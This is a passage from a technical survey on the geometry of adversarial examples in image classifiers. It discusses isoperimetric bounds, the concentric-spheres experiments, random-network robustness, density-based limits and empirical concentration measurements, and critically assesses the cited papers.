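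Larger random samples would not help much, because every extra bit in the target halves the number of accepted strings. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that if the attacker's budget grows faster than log n, no algorithm can reliably learn a robust conjunction from polynomially many uniformly random examples. If the budget grows no faster than log n, this is possible. A budget proportional to √n is therefore far more than an attacker needs to defeat learning from random examples.

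The difficulty disappears if someone can choose any string and ask for its true label. They can submit 100 strings, each with a single 0 in a different position. The target rejects a string exactly when it requires the bit that is 0, so the 100 labels identify the whole rule.

### Two concentric spheres

Theorem 4.7 gives the greatest distance to a mistake that a given error rate allows, but trained networks could fall far short of it. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) measured how close networks came to a similar limit on a simple artificial task. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere the point is on. Each sphere is equally likely, and the points are uniform over its surface.

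The first network had two hidden layers and was trained on 50 million different points. Gilmer and colleagues tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere and found no errors. They then ran projected gradient descent, returning each point to the surface of its own sphere after every step. This keeps the true label the same, so the three definitions of success coincide for points that the network classified correctly before the attack.

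The attack found errors close to typical points. On the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error it found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Below 100 dimensions the attack found no errors, though it may have missed some. At 100 dimensions the average distance settled at about 0.7.

The limit comes from an isoperimetric inequality for the sphere. Among all error regions of a given size, the one with the greatest average distance to a random point is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. In n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the inner sphere is close to normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For a small error region with share μ, the greatest possible average distance is therefore about

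Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

In 500 dimensions, the limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, 0.14 for 0.1%, and 0.21 for one in a million. Doubling the 1% limit requires reducing the error rate by a factor of about 6,000.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks to compare with this limit. They used three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters, and training sets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. At several stages of training, they used a million random points to estimate each network's error rate and 100 attacks to estimate the average distance to an error. Nearly all the results were close to the limit, and a few were slightly above it because of measurement noise.

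This agreement covers only the stages at which a million random points contained some errors. After full training, the first network's average distance to the nearest error is further below the limit. The network made no errors on 10 million points, so its error rate on the inner sphere is very likely below 3 in 10 million. That puts the limit at 0.22 or more, while the measured distance is 0.18. A classifier with about a hundred times as many errors could have the same average distance. The true gap may be even larger, because the attack can miss the nearest error and overestimate the distance.

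One of the designs shows how a network can be extremely accurate but still have nearby errors. It squares the values of its hidden units and adds them up, so its boundary is always an ellipsoid, with one coefficient for each of the 500 dimensions. The network is perfect if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. With unlimited training data, all 500 coefficients fell in that range. With a million training points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were outside the range. The paper's text gives 325 such coefficients and an estimated error rate of about 10^(−20), while a figure caption gives 394 and 10^(−11).

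A random point has a little of its length in every dimension, so the errors from coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can stop them from cancelling by moving the point towards dimensions whose coefficients are too high. Training can create this weakness. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect solution, further training reduced its average loss, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

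### Does robustness require lower error?

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, on the spheres, the only way to make networks much more robust is to reduce their error. In *Adversarial Spheres*, a workshop abstract of the same research, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues call the networks' vulnerability "a logical consequence of the amount of test error observed".

The theorem alone does not prove this conclusion, because it sets only an upper limit on distance, and a network below the limit can become more robust without becoming more accurate. The conclusion also depends on the finding that trained networks were already near the limit, which is well supported for networks with measurable error but less so for the most accurate ones.

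The same geometry implies that ordinary errors also lie close to correctly classified points. If the misclassified points form a cap containing 1% of the inner sphere, they are on average only about 0.015 from a correctly classified point. Gilmer and colleagues infer that there is no hope of finding a feature that distinguishes adversarial examples from other mistakes on this task.

Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* how to combine very low error on the spheres with robustness. Their method relies on the fact that distances between random points are nearly constant in high dimensions. Two points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one from each about 1.64. The method links any two points closer than about 1.49, which joins the inner points into one cluster and leaves the outer points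 isolated. Moving a new point by up to 0.0375 almost never changes its links, so its label stays the same.

Garg and colleagues present this as a reply to the sphere study, but it is compatible with the theorem. Their method is robust because its error is tiny, with the share of points it gets wrong shrinking exponentially with dimension. The permitted change is also small. Even with an error of 1%, only about 7% of points would lie within 0.0375 of a mistake if the error region were a cap. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) also turns low error into robustness. On the spheres, its guarantee covers smaller perturbations than the cap would allow.

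Low test error does not guarantee robustness if the attacker can produce inputs that the test could never contain. In an example from Gourdeau and colleagues, the first two bits of every string in the data are equal. The true label is either the first bit or the second, and no amount of data can show which. A classifier that copies the wrong bit makes no errors on the data, but it misclassifies any of these inputs once either bit is flipped. This problem does not arise in Theorem 4.7, where uniform sampling can draw every string, or in the sphere study, where the attack stays on the spheres.

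Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry and doubts that it explains practical adversarial examples by itself. Gilmer and colleagues' search for a similar limit on handwritten digits supports this doubt. They drew a flat boundary across the direction in which the digits vary most, so that 1% of test images lay beyond it. If those images were the errors, the average distance to an error would be 6.59 in the 2-norm. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had an average distance of 1.3. A network trained on adversarial examples had twice the error rate, 1.4%, but an estimated average distance of 5.0.

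## Neural networks tested on uniformly random inputs

The geometric limits apply to every classifier, so they don't show how robust any particular neural network is. Researchers have compared actual networks with these limits by testing them on uniformly random inputs. They tested both trained networks and networks whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, were set at random.

### Networks with random weights

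De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, studied networks that give each n-bit string one of two labels, depending on whether a single output is positive or negative. They found that the nearest string with the other label is, on average, at least about this many flips away:

√(n / (2π ln n))

For 784-bit strings, this is 4.3 flips.

The result assumes that n is large, that the weights are independent and normally distributed, and that the layers are wide enough for the outputs to follow a joint normal distribution, which is exactly true only for infinitely wide layers. The constant applies to networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. With other units, the distance grows with n in the same way, but the constant can be exponentially small in the number of layers.

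A rough calculation explains the formula. Suppose a typical output has size 1. Flipping one bit changes it by about 2/√n, but the attacker can choose the best of n flips, which is about √(2 ln n) times as effective as a typical one. The output therefore reaches zero after about √(n/(8 ln n)) flips, close to the exact result. Random flips partly cancel, so the same reasoning gives about n/4 flips. In experiments, they needed about n/3, or 260 flips for a 784-bit string.

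The proof calculates how many strings at a given distance have the other label, averaged over all random networks. At short distances this average tends to zero, which proves the "at least" in the result. At longer distances it is enormous, but a few unusual networks could account for that, so the average alone does not prove that a typical network has such a string. The evidence for that comes from experiments, in which the average distance across 1,000 random networks of each size matched the formula's constant to within 1.5%.

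For the brightness classifier, the average distance to the nearest string with the other label is about √(n/2π) bit flips. For a random network, it is smaller by a factor of √(ln n), which is only 2.6 for 784 bits. If a coin toss decided each string's label instead, the distance would almost always be one flip.

De Palma and colleagues also ran exhaustive searches on small networks to find the nearest string with a different label. They used a new random network and a new random string each time, so their results give the pooled robust fraction averaged over random networks. The last row is an exact calculation, included for comparison.

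| Classifier | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, 50 bits | 55% | 27% | 12% | 5% |
| Random network, 100 bits | 62% | 35% | 19% | 9% |
| Random network, 150 bits | 71% | 45% | 27% | 15% |
| Brightness classifier, 100 bits | 84% | 69% | 55% | 43% |

These averages combine untrained networks with very different class shares. In the normal approximation, the outputs of a network with two hidden layers for two unrelated strings have a correlation of about 0.49, because both depend on the same weights. The share of strings with a positive output is therefore almost equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A single label covers more than 90% of the strings in about one in five networks with two hidden layers, and in about three in five with ten.

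### Random convolutional networks

*Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* covers fully connected networks, in which each unit receives every output of the previous layer. A follow-up, *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020), extends the lower limit to real-valued inputs and almost any architecture. If an input's entries are of similar size, an attacker must change the input by at least about 1/√n of its size, up to logarithmic factors, in every p-norm with p ≥ 1.

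*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves limits in the other direction. Most image classifiers use convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at each position of their input. Here the input has n positions with d channels each, and the label again depends on the sign of one output.

The first theorem requires d to be even and each unit's activation function to be odd, meaning that negating the unit's total input negates its output. Only the first layer has to be convolutional and random, and there can be any number of later layers, of any width. For any fixed input, a random network of this kind has an adversarial example nearby with high probability. Because this holds for each input, it also holds for a uniformly random one.

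The proof rotates the channel values at all positions in the same way. A random first layer has no preferred direction, so an input and its rotated versions are all equally likely to be far from a change of label. When d is even, one of the rotations negates the whole input, which reverses the sign of the output, so each sign occurs on half of the rotated inputs. An isoperimetric inequality for rotations then implies that nearly all of the rotated inputs are close to one with the opposite output sign.

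For a fully connected network with 150,528 inputs, which counts as a single position with 150,528 channels, the theorem gives a 99% chance of an adversarial example within 3.4% of the input's length. The theorem is much weaker for convolutional networks that take photographs as input. It does not cover colour images, because they have three channels and it requires an even number. With four channels, the guaranteed distance would be more than four times the input's length, whereas negating the input changes the label at a distance of only twice its length.

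A second theorem covers ReLU networks of fixed depth in which every layer is convolutional. It requires the number of channels, including those in the input, to grow faster than the logarithm of the input's total size, so it does not cover three-channel images either. Daniely acknowledges that neither proof gives a way to find the adversarial example, whereas earlier work on fully connected networks showed that gradient methods find one.

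### Random strings compared with digits

De Palma and colleagues also trained 400 networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even in 784-pixel black-and-white images. The networks classified about 98.8% of test digits correctly. For uniformly random images, the average distance to the other label was still very close to 4.3 pixel flips, as the formula for untrained networks predicts. Correctly classified test digits were about 10.5 flips from the other label, and misclassified ones 2.3. The search flipped the most effective pixel at each step, so it could have missed shorter routes, but it agreed well with exhaustive search on small networks.

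In these networks, random images are less than half as far from the boundary as digits are. An exact count for two smaller networks gave the opposite result. Yang and colleagues point out that researchers expect trained networks to have adversarial inputs, so learning that one exists may not be informative. Counting them is more useful, and *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) did so across all of the roughly 10^77 possible black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels.

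The method translates the network into a logical circuit of a special form that makes its accepted inputs easy to count. It then builds a second circuit that accepts an image only if the first accepts it and all its one-pixel variations. These images are exactly the class members that survive any single pixel flip. Repeating the step gives those that survive two flips, then three, and so on. Dividing each count by the class size would give the class's exact robust fraction at every perturbation size. The circuits can grow exponentially with repetition, so the method is practical only for small networks.

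The two networks had the same design and both separated 1s from 2s, but their training started from different random weights. Their accuracies on test digits were similar, at 98.2% and 96.9%. The table compares the networks' average distances with those De Palma and colleagues found.

| Network | Flips from a random image | Flips from a test digit |
|---|---|---|
| Odd or even, 784 pixels | 4.3 | 10.5 (if correctly classified) |
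| 1 or 2, 256 pixels, first network | 11.77 | 4.47 |
| 1 or 2, 256 pixels, second network | 3.62 | 2.61 |

Unequal class sizes can explain the average distance of 11.77 flips. The filters in this design never reach the right and bottom edges of the image, so at most 169 pixels can affect the label. If two classes split the 169-bit strings evenly, the average distance can't exceed about 5.7 flips, even if both classes are Hamming balls. By Harper's inequality, an average of 11.77 is possible only if the larger class contains at least about 95% of the strings.

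*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* recommends the first network because it is more robust. The test digits support that choice, but the first network is only 1.7 times as robust as the second on digits, compared with more than three times as robust on random images. Much of the difference on random images could come from the size of the first network's larger class.

### How trained networks label noise

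Few studies measure class shares directly. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, gave a million white-noise images to a network that classified 99.2% of handwritten test digits correctly. It labelled most of the images 8. Borji and Lin suggest this is because an 8 shares a lot of structure with other digits. If the noise is close to uniform, the class "8" fills more than half of the space, so Dai and Gifford's theorem does not apply to it.

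The imbalance was much greater for seven networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Each network labelled a million artificial images. ResNet101 spread them most evenly across the labels, but it never used 539 of the 1,000. DenseNet201 used only two labels, and SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet each gave all million images a single label. By the 3/N rule for outcomes that never occur in N samples, a network assigns each label it never used to at most about three in a million such images, with 95% confidence.

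These figures don't measure each class's share of the uniform image space, because Borji and Lin built the ImageNet test images by adding striped patterns with random weights, using statistics from small photographs. The images were 32 pixels wide, whereas the networks were trained on images 224 pixels wide. True uniform noise could produce a different split.

In another experiment, *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* examined a network that separated 0s from 1s with 98.7% accuracy. In one test image of a 0, three white pixels were enough to make the network output "0", whatever the values of the other 253. One in eight random images has those three pixels white, so the class "0" must fill at least 12.5% of the input space. That class includes images that look like a 1 to a person.

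### The volume close to a boundary

Exact counts are not available for larger networks, but sampling and attacks can estimate how many inputs are close to a change of label. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* estimates the boundary volume in a region by taking the share of random points for which an attack finds another label within a distance ε and multiplying it by the region's volume.

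The purpose is to measure the area of the boundary. A formula published by Hermann Weyl in 1939 implies that a thin enough layer around a smooth surface has a volume proportional to the surface's area. The paper treats a larger area as a sign of a more complicated classifier. It measures distance in the ∞-norm and samples three regions:

| Region | How the points are drawn | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Whole input space | Every channel uniformly from 0 to 1 | 0.0005 to 0.002 |
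| Around the training images | Every channel of a training image shifted by up to 0.2 | 0.002 to 0.003 |
| Between classes | The same shift, starting from a point on the boundary between two training images | 0.0003 to 0.001 |

To find a starting point for the third region, the method takes two training images with different labels and repeatedly halves the line between them, keeping the half where the label changes. After ten halvings the point is very close to a boundary. For convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the shift in the second and third regions is 0.05 instead of 0.2.

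The paper sets each region's volume to 1, so one minus the boundary volume of the whole input space estimates the pooled robust fraction at size ε. As with any estimate based on an attack, the true fraction may be lower. Each measurement uses 100,000 points, which keeps the sampling error below about 0.3 percentage points in 95% of cases.

The attack is a more serious source of error. It takes a single step based on how the network's error changes near the input. The paper reports that after long training this rate of change was often too small to compute for points far from the boundary, which made the attack much less effective, and it recommends a different attack for such regions. Uniform noise is mostly far from the training data, so failed attacks could make a network seem much more robust on noise than it is.

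Neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image are 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart, which is more than any value of ε in the table. A perturbation that small cannot turn one 8-bit image into another, so the pooled robust fraction of the finite image space is 100% at all these values of ε. The estimates are for the continuous cube that contains the images.

One of the paper's theorems incorrectly gives the average ratio of the 2-norm distance to the ∞-norm distance from a random flat boundary as about 0.8. This ratio can't be below 1, because the 2-norm of a change is never smaller than its ∞-norm. The correct value is larger by a factor of √n, or about 44 for CIFAR-10 images. The error does not affect comparisons between networks with inputs of the same size.

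The main experiments varied the rate of dropout, with ten networks trained for each setting. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step. In convolutional networks, the boundary volume around the training images was smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. The volume between classes generally rose with the dropout rate. Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern.

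The paper leaves the whole input space out of this comparison because noisy measurements made the results less informative. The whole input space is the only one of the three regions whose boundary volume corresponds to the pooled robust fraction. The noise may have come partly from class shares, which differ greatly between random starting weights in De Palma and colleagues' model, but the paper does not test this.

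### Regions of confident classification

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, also start from uniform noise, but they look for images that a network labels with confidence. For each class, they define a "perceptual manifold" as the set of all inputs to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 90%. To find members of this set, they:

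1. Draw an image uniformly at random.
2. Change it slightly in the direction that most increases the network's probability for the chosen class.
3. Return any channel that has left the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end of the range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and stop as soon as the probability passes 90%.

They then estimate the dimension of the set in two ways. The participation ratio measures how many directions the samples vary in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their main perpendicular directions, it equals:

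(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the first method gives a dimension of k. The second method compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. It underestimates high dimensions unless there are enormous numbers of samples.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 channel values. One standard network had 94.8% accuracy on ordinary test images and 0% under attack. For the images it confidently assigned to a class, the participation ratio was about 3,060, and the nearest-neighbour method gave at least 500. For the natural images in a class, the same two estimates were about 10 and 20. Salvatore and colleagues argue that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network must confidently classify exponentially more images as members of a class than people would. They argue that this explains adversarial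 examples, because a set that fills so much of the space must come close to every image.

They tested two predictions on 18 networks from RobustBench. Networks with higher robust accuracy had confident regions of lower dimension, and those regions were farther from random noise. For the most robust networks, the two dimension estimates fell to about 250 and 150. The average squared distance from noise was close to zero for the highest-dimensional regions and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. For comparison, the squared distance between two random images is about 512.

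Nearly all the samples looked like noise, but some from a network with a robust accuracy of 71% were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer. These came from the network's classes with the lowest participation ratios.

### Dimension and class share

A class can have a high dimension and still fill little of the space. If the twenty-bit rule is applied to strings of 3,072 bits, the strings it accepts vary equally in the 3,052 positions it ignores, so the class has a participation ratio of 3,052 but contains only about one string in a million. The set of images that differ from a given photograph by at most one brightness level per channel varies in all 3,072 directions and occupies a vastly smaller share of image space.

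Salvatore and colleagues support their argument with a model in which the confident region is an ellipsoid at a random position. In their formula, the distance from a random image to the ellipsoid depends on the ellipsoid's size as well as its dimension. An extremely small ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions is still at a squared distance of about 512, the same as a single random point.

The sampling method also biases the samples toward the edge of the confident region. Gradient ascent moves each random image only until it just passes 90% confidence, so the samples stay near their starting points. If the movement is small, they keep nearly all the variation of the original noise. A uniform sample of the region would come from drawing random images and keeping those that already pass 90%.

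That is probably what happened with the standard network. A million images of pure noise, with no network involved, have an expected participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because the sample is finite. The reported figure is almost the same, at about 3,060. For ImageNet images, which have 150,528 channel values, a million noise images would give about 130,800, and the paper reports over 130,000 for a standard ResNet-50. These figures show that a short move from noise reaches each class, but they provide little information about the region's shape elsewhere.

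This also weakens the second prediction. When a region is close to noise, the samples stay noisy and the participation ratio is automatically high, so part of the link between dimension and distance comes from the method.

The starting point can greatly change the result. In one published check, starting the ascent from images of a single plain colour gave a participation ratio of about 3 and a nearest-neighbour estimate of about 13. The same publication argued that natural photographs are only some of the images people would recognise, since people still recognise a cat when there is faint noise over the picture or strong noise around it. Adding such noise raised both estimates for recognisable images to roughly 250, about the same as the participation ratio of the most robust networks.

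The 90% threshold also affects the comparison between networks. Salvatore and colleagues state that when robust networks classify a test image correctly, they typically give the correct class a probability of only 60% to 70%, while standard networks often give it at least 95%. A robust network's confident region therefore excludes many photographs that the network labels correctly. The region's greater distance from noise could partly reflect the network's lower confidence.

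### Distance from noise and distance from photographs

The distances don't depend on the dimension estimates, and they are closer to what the robust fraction measures. Each may overestimate the shortest distance, because gradient ascent may not take the most direct route. Each is also the distance to a confident answer for one chosen class, whereas an input stops being robust as soon as an allowed perturbation can change its label to any other. The robust fraction can therefore be low even when the confident regions are far away.

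To check whether distances from noise are relevant to real images, Salvatore and colleagues repeated the ascent from natural images of other classes, with "truck" as the target. Across their networks, the distance from natural images was strongly correlated with the distance from noise and was consistently slightly smaller. This is good evidence that distances from noise can be used to rank networks by how far images are from a confident "truck", at least among networks on which gradient ascent works. The researchers avoided networks whose gradients are hard to follow, and the ascent failed for two combinations of network and class.

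The digit experiments suggest that the distances themselves carry over less well. The two networks that separated 1s from 2s ranked in the same order on random images and test digits, but in both, random images were farther from the boundary than digits were. In the networks that separated odd from even digits, random images were much closer to the boundary than digits were.

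## Classes of natural photographs

Photographs and scanned digits occupy so little of the image space that a classifier can use one rule for them and another for everything else. The robust fraction of a class then does not measure how well the classifier withstands attacks on photographs.

Suppose a classifier of 784-pixel black-and-white images stores a million handwritten digits, and every odd digit differs from every even one in more than 40 pixels. An image within 20 pixel flips of a stored digit gets that digit's label, "odd" or "even". Any other image is labeled "odd" if it has an odd number of white pixels and "even" otherwise. Every stored digit keeps its label under up to 20 flips. But fewer than 10^46 of the 10^236 possible images are within 20 flips of a stored digit, and a single flip changes the label of practically all the others. The robust fraction of each class at one flip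 is therefore below 10^(−189).

A classifier could use the odd/even rule near the stored digits and the dark/light rule everywhere else, with the same two labels. The robust fraction of the darker class at 14 flips would still be 31%, but a single flip would change any stored digit's label, and a uniform sample would never reveal this.

### A limit based on density

Proving a theorem about photographs requires some information about how they are distributed. Here a category means the real images of one kind, such as all photographs of cats, while a class still means everything that a classifier labels "cat".

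*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* describes each class of images by a probability density on a cube in which each channel can take any value from 0 to 1. The density is 1 everywhere if the images are spread uniformly over the cube. If they are confined to a part of the cube with volume V, the density must reach at least 1/V somewhere. The theorem uses only the density's maximum value, U.

Suppose the class for a category fills at most half of the cube. An image drawn at random from the category is then either misclassified or within a 2-norm distance ε of an image with another label, with probability at least:

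1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

The proof starts from the isoperimetric inequality for the cube. Whatever the shape of the class, the points in it that are more than ε from its edge have a total volume of at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε). The category's probability density is at most U, so the share of its images that are safe is at most U times this volume.

The theorem as printed has 2π in the exponent instead of π. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) points out the mistake and gives the version above, which the original proof supports.

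For uniform images, U is 1, and the bound guarantees that 99% are misclassified or attackable at ε = 0.95, regardless of image size. This is close to the universal limit for large bit depths. For larger U, the same guarantee requires ε to be roughly √(ln U / π).

In high dimensions, U can be very large even for a category that is spread widely. Suppose a category's images are 224 pixels wide, in colour, and uniformly distributed over the middle 99.7% of the range of each channel of each pixel. U is then about 10^196, and the 99% guarantee starts at ε = 12. If the images cover only half of each range, the guarantee starts at ε = 182, which is more than the average distance between two random images.

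Even when the bound is weak, a robust classifier may not exist. The 99.7% category is hardly easier to protect than the full cube, because fading a random image slightly towards grey moves it by only about 0.3 and puts it inside the smaller cube. A class that left a wide margin around most of the category would therefore fill more than half of the space. This and the isoperimetric inequality imply that at least 99% of the category is misclassified or attackable at ε = 1.3. The bound gives a much weaker result because it depends only on the distribution's peak.

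### Larger digits and more varied pictures

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* uses enlarged handwritten digits to show that higher resolution alone need not make classification more fragile. Each pixel becomes a b by b block of identical pixels. Averaging each block lets a classifier for small digits handle large ones, and enlarging small digits lets a classifier for large digits handle them. Both conversions preserve robustness if the permitted 2-norm of the perturbation is b times larger for the large digits, as the 2-norm of the image is. The best possible robustness relative to the image's 2-norm is therefore the same at every resolution.

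After adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, the 2-norm of the perturbation needed for a given attack success rate doubled each time the image width doubled, from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels. Networks with ordinary training did not achieve this, and attacks on the enlarged digits were much easier.

The paper also compared digits 56 pixels wide, which have 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. The paper attributes this to photographs varying more than digits and having a lower peak density. That is plausible, but the experiment did not measure U, and the two data sets differ in many other ways.

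### When a robust classifier can exist

The density bound fails for categories packed into a small volume. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves a converse, that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one category is packed this way.

Inputs lie in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, and an attack can change each input by a vector with a 2-norm of up to ε. If a classifier fails on at most a fraction δ of inputs under attack, some category has at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set of volume at most C·e^(−nε), where C is the volume of the corresponding class.

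Removing every point within ε of another label leaves at most (1 − ε)^n of the class's original volume. This follows from the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a theorem about the volumes of combined sets. The bound is less than e^(−nε), and with n = 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.1 it is about 10^(−141). All the images that the classifier handles robustly must lie within this remaining volume.

Part of this conclusion follows from the theorem's assumption that every input is at least ε from the edge of the ball. All inputs therefore already lie in a smaller ball with at most e^(−nε) of the volume. Beyond this, the theorem shows that the category must be small compared with its own class.

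The condition is also less strict for ordinary images than it looks in the unit ball. In the cube, a common test size for CIFAR-10 is ε = 0.5. The inequality behind the density bound allows the images in a class that survive a change of this size to fill about 10% of the cube. Their share has to shrink exponentially only if the permitted 2-norm grows in proportion to √n, which keeps the average change per channel constant.

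Small volume is necessary for a robust classifier to exist but not sufficient, since two categories could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the categories to be separated. Each category must have a set that contains at least 1 − δ of its images, and at most a fraction γ of its images may lie within 2ε of the other categories' sets. Some classifier then fails on at most δ + γ of inputs under attack. It assigns each category's label to every point within ε of that category's set. These enlarged sets do not overlap if the original sets are more than 2ε apart.

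In one example, two categories lie on a sphere. The first lies within 0.1 radians of a point P, and its density rises without limit towards P. U is therefore infinite, and the sphere version of the density bound gives no information about this category. The second category is uniform over the rest of the sphere. A flat cut at the edge of the small cap separates the two, but a cut farther out is safer. In 1,000 dimensions, nearly all of the second category is about 1.57 radians from P, so a cut at 0.8 radians protects over 99% of both categories against moves of up to 0.6 radians.

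Because people classify natural images robustly, Pal and colleagues infer that these images are probably packed into small volumes. Their theorem gives no practical way to find these volumes, so a robust classifier could exist even if no known training method finds it.

### Measuring concentration in real data

Another approach measures how quickly an error region grows when the inputs are real images. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues searched for error regions that contain a given share of the images but have as few other images as possible nearby. If a small perturbation could move most images into even the best such region, every classifier with that error rate would be fragile.

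For changes limited in the ∞-norm, their search works as follows:

1. Rank the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, and select a share q with the smallest distances.
2. Group the selected images into T clusters and enclose each cluster in a box.
3. Treat everything outside the boxes as the error region.
4. Adjust q until the region contains at least the required share of images and has as few others as possible within reach.
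5. Count the test images in the region, then those within the permitted distance of it.

The table gives some of the results on test images. MNIST is the standard collection of handwritten digits.

| Images | Largest change to any channel | In the error region | In or near it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.7% | 8.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.9% | 18.1% |
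| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.3% | 28.8% |

Mahloujifar and colleagues also searched for regions made of balls, which suit the 2-norm. On CIFAR-10, a region containing 5.14% of the images grew to only 5.83% under perturbations with a 2-norm of up to 0.49. If the images were uniformly distributed in the same cube, the isoperimetric inequality implies that a region of that size would grow to at least 34%. For digits, a region containing 1.07% of the images grew to 2.19% at a 2-norm of 1.58, whereas with uniform images it would grow to at least 95%.

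Trained networks did much worse than these regions on photographs. An adversarially trained network misclassified 12.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 53.0% under attack at 8/255, while a region of similar size grew from 14.2% to 29.2%. On digits, attacks at 0.3 raised the network's error from 1.2% to 10.7%, and the comparable region grew from 1.35% to 8.3%. Concentration could therefore account for most of the network's vulnerability on digits, but not on photographs.

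The search can miss a better region, so these figures may overstate the unavoidable growth. They also depend on having enough images. At 8/255 the CIFAR-10 region grew to contain 13.7% of the training images but 18.1% of the test images, and using too many boxes widened this gap.

Suitable error regions consist mostly of unusual images left over after the boxes cover the dense clusters. To have such an error region, a classifier would have to label nearly all other images correctly. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that learning such a classifier may be much harder than finding the region, or even infeasible.

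### The same pictures at several resolutions

MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and comparing them with larger photographs changes the subject as well as the resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoided this by shrinking the same high-resolution images to several sizes. They used three data sets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
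- ResynthDB has 17,411 images made by ten image generators, and the task is to identify the generator.

To estimate a category's volume, they enclosed its images in a box. The sides of the box follow the images' principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the images vary most, then next most, and so on. Multiplying the lengths of the sides gives the volume V, from which they calculated a rate:

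λ = −ln(V) / n

The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is e^(−λ). If λ stays the same as n grows, the volume shrinks exponentially, and if λ rises, it shrinks faster.

| Images enclosed | 32 pixels wide | 48 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average category | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, all images | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30, average category | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
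| Food-30, all images | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, average category | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, all images | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

For VegSeed, the typical side falls from 0.45 to 0.05, and at 96 pixels the box fills about 10^(−34,900) of the cube. For comparison, a single 8-bit image treated as a box with sides of 1/256 has a rate of 5.5.

These rates make the density bound useless. The bound is informative only when the mean squared change per channel exceeds about λ/π. This means changing a typical channel by half of its range at a rate of 0.80, and by 96% of its range at a rate of 2.91. The attacks in the study needed changes of about 0.1% to 1% of the range.

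### How far to trust the boxes

The volume estimates depend heavily on altered copies of the photographs. A 96-by-96-pixel colour image has 27,648 values, but a VegSeed category has only 300 photographs. These can vary in only a few hundred directions, so the box would be flat in all the others and its volume would be zero. To avoid this, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues produced at least 30,000 images per category by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. They made 100 altered versions of each VegSeed photograph.

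They describe this as a numerical device and don't present the altered images as a faithful sample of the category. Most of the box's sides therefore reflect how the alterations vary. New photographs of seeds might vary more, in which case the box is too small and λ is too high. But the box also includes a lot of empty space between and around the images, which makes λ too low. It isn't clear which error is larger.

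The rates are thousands of times too high for the density bound to apply to the attacks in the study, and even a large error would probably not change that. The exact rates, and the conclusion that volumes shrink faster than exponentially, are less certain.

Most of the shrinkage is also common to all the images in a data set. At 96 pixels, VegSeed has a rate of 2.31 as a whole and 2.91 for its average category. Neighbouring pixels in any photograph tend to be similar, especially at higher resolutions. The boxes are therefore good evidence that photographs occupy little space, but they do not show that the categories are far enough apart for a robust classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider that condition generally intractable to test for real images.

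### Less distortion at higher resolution

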